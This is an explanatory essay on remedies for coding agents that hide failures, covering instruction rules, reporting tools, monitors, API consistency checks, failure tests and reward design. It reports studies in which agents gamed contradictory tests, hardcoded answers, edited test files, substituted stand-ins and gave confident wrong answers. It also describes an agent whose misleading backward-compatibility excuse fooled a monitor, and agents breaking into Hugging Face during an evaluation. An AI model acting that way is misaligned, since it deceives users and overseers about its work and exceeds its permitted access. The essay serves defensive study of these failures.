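The electricity supplier's program would have stopped on the first night if it had contained `record["kwh"]` instead of `record.get("kwh", 0)`. A coding agent can write either line. To get the line that stops the program, developers can instruct the agent to write it, give the agent a way to report that it is stuck, check its answers and code, or train the model differently.

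### Rules in an instruction file

Most coding agents load a file of standing instructions, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, when they start work. Developers who have had trouble with masked failures add rules like these:

```
- Let errors reach the caller. Logging an error is not handling it.
- Read required fields with row["price"], never row.get("price", 0).
- Do not make up a value because the real one is missing.
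- If you lack data or access, stop and tell me.
```

According to OpenAI, Codex inserts the file's text before the user's request, and a file in a subfolder overrides a more general one. A team could therefore set stricter rules for its payment code than for its product pages.

A rule about exceptions may have to compete with a lot of other text for the model's attention. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and found them generally long and difficult to read. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research in which developers focused on what a program should do and rarely wrote rules about security or performance, so rules about failure may also be rare.

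Agents follow such rules only some of the time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reviews several trials. In one, compliance with rules in the prompt was 67.0%. In another, agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. In a third, of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the file's structure made no detectable difference to compliance. A rule therefore probably belongs in the file that loads automatically, but an agent may still break it there, as Matter's agents usually did.

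Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex bans silent defaults, but it also tells the agent to deliver working code, to "make reasonable assumptions" when details are missing, and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. An agent without a password for the sales database could treat invented sales figures as a reasonable assumption. The prompt does let the agent end by naming an obstacle and asking about it, so a developer could remove the ambiguity by adding that missing data or access always counts as an obstacle.

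Some developers also recommend a second pass. Once the agent has finished, they ask it to reread its changes and rewrite any code that returns a placeholder after a failure, so that it raises a descriptive error instead. The page of best-selling products would then contain this:

```python
def best_sellers():
    raise NotImplementedError("No access to the sales database")
```

A second pass may help because a model can miss one of ten rules while writing a program but recognise the violation when checking only for that. This is plausible, but it is based on users' experience, not a controlled comparison. The review request should probably be specific, since the language model that reviewed trading programs approved every faulty one when asked only whether each program matched its description. A second pass also takes more time and money, and could remove a legitimate fallback, such as the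 saved exchange rates labelled with their date.

### A permitted way to stop

A rule against inventing values doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. Zhong and colleagues varied this part of the prompt in their experiment with contradictory tests. In the loosest prompt, they told the model to pass all the tests without modifying them. In the strictest, they told it to stop if a test was flawed, identify the test and explain the problem.

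On small, single-function tasks, the strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. It did not significantly change how many ordinary tasks the models solved. But on tasks in real repositories, it reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Perhaps the agent loses track of the instruction during longer work, or a contradiction is harder to notice among many files.

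Letting models flag an error and stop helped more on the repository tasks. The researchers told the models to submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task, which ended the run. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Adding the option slightly reduced the number of ordinary tasks that models solved, presumably because some gave up on tasks they could have finished.

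Across all models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Gomez (2026) tested a reporting tool more systematically in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Eight models worked on nine programming-contest problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. A run counted as test gaming if the model hardcoded an answer or changed a test file. The tool let the model report a fault to an independent authority, and a written policy explicitly prohibited both kinds of gaming. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

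| What the model received | Runs with test gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither policy nor tool | 23.6% |
| One sentence against gaming | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

The tool alone did little better than one extra sentence. With the policy and the tool together, six of the eight models stopped gaming the tests, and the two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. Gomez found no detectable change in cost or the number of problems solved, although the policy alone made runs about 14% more expensive.

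The models mentioned a problem with the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213. They could have reported it in the answer every time, so having the opportunity to report does not seem to be enough. The prompt that came with the tool also included advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the tool.

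Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. But every problem in the runs with the tool had a fault. Gomez tested nine sound problems only without the tool, so the study doesn't show how often models with the tool would report a fault that isn't there.

### Matter's test of the same remedies

Matter tested these remedies on agents that could not get a required package. The agents ran in a simple, purpose-built harness with one tool for running commands and one for finishing the job. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a stand-in for the missing package.

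| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Written policy | 16 | 16 |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt that bans stand-ins and says to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The same prompt, reporting tool and automatic stop | 0 | 0 |

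Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. The tool and the policy both came from Gomez's study. The tool's list of problems to report did not include missing packages, which may have discouraged the models from using it, and the policy mentioned fake data but not replacement packages. Both models did much better when they had the tool and a policy that explicitly mentioned replacement packages.

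The prompt with the ban illustrates why the agent needs a way to finish. Qwen built a stand-in during only three of its 16 runs, but the other 13 continued until they hit the 60-step limit. A user would have paid for those steps without learning what was wrong. In the last version, the harness ended the run as soon as it accepted a report, and 15 of Qwen's 16 runs ended this way.

Even 0 of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. For Qwen, the last version was also not significantly better than the two versions that left two or three stand-ins. Matter didn't test the ban and the tool in the prompt without the automatic stop, so we don't know how much the stop contributed.

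Agents raised no false alarms in a third repository, which had everything they needed, and they set it up in all eight runs of every version. That repository came with a documented set-up script, though, and one that was harder to set up might have produced some false alarms.

### Moving the remedy to existing harnesses

Matter then added the last version to Repo2Run and SetupX, using Qwen3.5-Plus. These harnesses normally read the agent's actions from its written replies. In a native tool call, the model instead requests a named tool in a built-in format, so the harness doesn't have to search the text for a command.

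| Version | Repo2Run: stand-ins | Repo2Run: reports | SetupX: stand-ins | SetupX: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 15 of 16 | 0 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Remedy added, reporting as a text command | 16 of 16 | 0 | 7 of 16 | 9 |
| Remedy added, all actions as native tool calls | 13 of 16 | 4 | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Native tool calls and a prompt with less emphasis on passing tests | 0 of 16 | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |

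In SetupX, changing the action format was enough. Repo2Run also needed the shorter prompt described earlier, which put less emphasis on passing the tests.

A team that copies a successful prompt into its own harness therefore can't assume the prompt will still work. The team could easily test the combination by giving the agent a task that requires a password it doesn't have and checking whether the agent stops. The test should include a few tasks the agent can complete, to see whether it also stops when it shouldn't.

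For some failures, the user can give the agent a better option than stopping. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of files they could not open, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest model's rose only from 0 to 4.2%. But somebody may have locked a file for a good reason, so an agent should change permissions only where the user has allowed it.

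### Checking the agent's answer

An agent that doesn't notice a failure won't report it, whatever tools it has. Kaynar and colleagues therefore added a second model, the Monitor, which watched for errors as the agent worked and suggested what to do next. Before the agent could submit an answer, the Monitor put it through several checks:

1. For sums, averages and counts, a program recalculates the result from the rows that the agent retrieved.
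2. A program looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' output and objects if it finds none of them.
3. If the answer contains no figure to check, the system asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once. The researchers compared this with their instruction to be honest about missing data.

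| Version | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without step 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The instruction adds almost no overhead and reduced wrong answers by a little over half as much as the Monitor did, mostly because agents reported failure instead of giving a wrong answer. The Monitor also raised the number of correct answers. Of the answers that agents gave, 16% were wrong with the full Monitor and 28% without it.

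This took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. The Monitor also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, so its advice may account for part of the gain. It sometimes flagged correct answers as wrong because it misidentified the calculation the task required. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers with the Monitor, but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones.

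Leaving the final check entirely to a language model worked badly. In an early version, the model raised 118 objections, including 39 to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. Using a program to compare figures was more reliable because it didn't depend on guessing whether an answer sounded right.

The Monitor reduced wrong answers on truncated data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If a tool returns half of a revenue table, recalculating the total from those rows gives the same $32,000 that the agent reported. The step-by-step supervision didn't help either, because it started only after an error had appeared. In 224 of 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted.

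Reading the full transcript of an agent's work also misses some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on small tasks but only 42% to 65% on tasks in repositories. In one task, the agent had to replace an outdated database setting, but the altered test passed only if the old setting took priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and called this backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted that explanation.

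### A warning or a missing number

A program needs information from outside a result to detect that the result is wrong when it looks normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) obtained this information by sending further queries to the same service. They studied APIs (interfaces through which programs request data from each other) that ignore part of a request and return a normal-looking answer. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 did this after at least one plausible mistake, such as a misspelt filter name.

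Suppose the shop's API should count red lamps, and 90 of its 400 lamps are red. If it ignores the colour, it returns 400. The harness can test the result with a simple rule:

red lamps + lamps that are not red = all lamps

If the filter works, the two filtered counts add up to the total (90 + 310 = 400). If the filter is ignored, all three queries return 400, so the filtered counts add up to 800 instead. The harness can then detect that the count is unreliable, but it can't determine the right count.

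Dip and colleagues tested several ways of using this check with seven open models. The last column gives the share of correct answers when the API worked.

| What happens after a failed check | Wrong answers, faulty API | Correct answers, working API |
|---|---|---|
| There is no check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
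| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed very little. In another version, a language model saw the check's results and flagged suspicious counts, but the agents still reported 77.4% of the flagged counts. Their stated confidence fell and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, so they had not simply overlooked it. A warning next to a usable number has much the same weakness as the log line in `get_price`.

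Allowing models to give no answer helped some more than others, with between 0 and 59% of answers wrong depending on the model. Plain warnings did work on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing its wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but its accuracy with a working API also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%. When the harness withheld the number, Sol gave no wrong answers and was always correct with a working API.

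Withholding a number doesn't recover the right one. With a faulty API, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and most of the time the user learned only that the count was unknown. If a quarter of all tasks involved a fault, the researchers' figures imply the following for 100 tasks:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| The harness withholds the number | 65 | 2 | 33 |

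The user would lose about three correct answers and avoid about 20 wrong ones. The trade-off is worse for faults that the check can't detect. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

Dip and colleagues also let the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. On the new faults, this produced more correct counts than withholding did (79 against 41). But the repair also became a silent fallback, because the harness marked 49 wrong counts as verified.

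API developers could prevent some of these faults more simply by rejecting any request with an unknown parameter. In tests with nine real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Without a check, 89.8% of the agents' answers were wrong. Rejecting such requests reduced this to 21.0%, about as low as the full system achieved.

### Checking the code

When an agent writes a program instead of answering a question, the checks have to apply to the code. The simplest check is a static analysis rule against catch-all handlers. CodeQL classifies its rule only as a "recommendation", so a team has to configure it to block changes that violate it, with an exemption for the top-level handler. Even then, the rule misses handlers that catch a specific exception and return 0. Stricter rules also raise more false alarms, and Yuan and colleagues' checker produced almost as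 many false alarms as new bugs.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns a project's own rules, written in an agent's instruction file, into automatic checks. A language model restates each instruction precisely, and the system generates a Python program that checks for compliance. For example, an instruction never to return a default after an exception could become a search for `return 0` inside exception handlers. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compliance was 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. An instruction such as "Do not invent data" would be much harder to check this way.

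Automatic checks need maintenance. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's record of 118 agent failures, describes a false alarm that returned weeks later. It also lists fixes that caused new failures, including a background timer meant to stop agents from editing outdated copies of files.

A result type makes a failure harder to overlook. The function returns either a price or an explicit failure, and the two have different types:

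```python
@dataclass
class Price:
    amount: float

@dataclass
class NoPrice:
    reason: str

def get_price(db, product_id) -> Price | NoPrice:
    ...
```

If `order_total` uses `get_price(db, 81).amount` without handling the failure, a type checker reports that `NoPrice` has no `amount`. Python doesn't enforce these types, so the project has to run the checker before accepting a change. The Rust compiler rejects code that uses such a result as a plain number.

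An agent can still satisfy the checker by substituting 0 for a missing price, which takes only a short call in Rust, `unwrap_or(0)`. But the 0 then appears in the code that calculates the bill, where a reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake. An agent can also silence the checker by declaring that a value has a different type. OpenAI's starter prompt asks Codex not to do this unnecessarily.

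### A test that breaks something on purpose

The most direct check is to make an operation fail and see whether the code reports it. For `save_order`, which returned "ok" even when the database rejected an order, the test could look like this:

```python
def test_save_order_reports_a_database_failure():
    db = Mock()
    db.insert.side_effect = ConnectionError("database is down")
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
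        save_order(db, {"item": "Lamp", "note": "Ring twice"})
```

The third line makes the stand-in database raise an exception when `save_order` tries to save the order. The test passes only if the function lets that exception through to its caller, so the version that returns "ok" fails and one without a handler passes.

The test should expect a specific exception. If it accepted any `Exception`, it would also pass when the function crashed because of a misspelt variable name. A team that wraps database errors in its own exception type should name that type in the test, or correct code will fail the test.

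The same method can expose placeholder data. If the shop switches off the sales database in a test environment and the page still reports 412 lamps sold, the figure comes from somewhere else. It might be a legitimate saved copy, in which case the page should show its date. Where such a fallback is permitted, the test should check for the date instead of an exception. For example, a test of `get_rate` could disconnect the exchange-rate service and check that the function returns a saved rate with its original time.

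These tests take work. A shop with 40 functions that call outside services would need 80 of them, one for a lost connection and one for a rejection in each function. An agent can write the code quickly, but someone who knows the business has to decide which failures should stop an order. Payments, stored records and permission checks may be sensible places to start.

The agent should not be able to edit these tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only tests avoided that loss, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test. A team could let the agent read most of the failure tests and keep a few hidden for the final check.

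### Changing what training rewards

Companies could use the same kind of test in training, so that the model is no longer rewarded for masking a failure. A disclosed fallback should be the correct response in some of the tasks, or the model may learn to raise an exception after every failure.

They could also reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible. According to Gomez, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation that included tasks that were impossible as configured. Afterward, OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing problems and proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

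The size of the reward isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct solution, for a correct report of a broken task, or for a cheat that the grader misses, and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be the chance that the task is broken, given what the model has seen. Let *s* be the chance that it solves a sound task, and *c* the chance that it gets away with cheating on a broken one. Reporting earns *q* on average, while carrying on earns (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *c*. Reporting therefore pays when

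*q* > *s* / (1 + *s* − *c*)

| Task | *s* | *c* | Reporting pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and the grader catches cheats | 0.9 | 0 | 47% |
| Easy, and the grader misses most cheats | 0.9 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Hard, and the grader catches cheats | 0.1 | 0 | 9% |
| Hard, and the grader misses most cheats | 0.1 | 0.8 | 33% |

If cheats usually succeed, a reward for honest reports has less effect, so the company also has to improve its tests. On hard tasks, the reward could instead teach a model to call a task broken when there is only a 10% chance that it is. Deducting half a point for each false report would raise the threshold for reporting a task as broken from a 9% chance to about 38%.

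Dip and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to refuse to answer when a result was unreliable. The model also refused on kinds of fault it had not seen in training, but only when the harness showed it the result of the consistency check.
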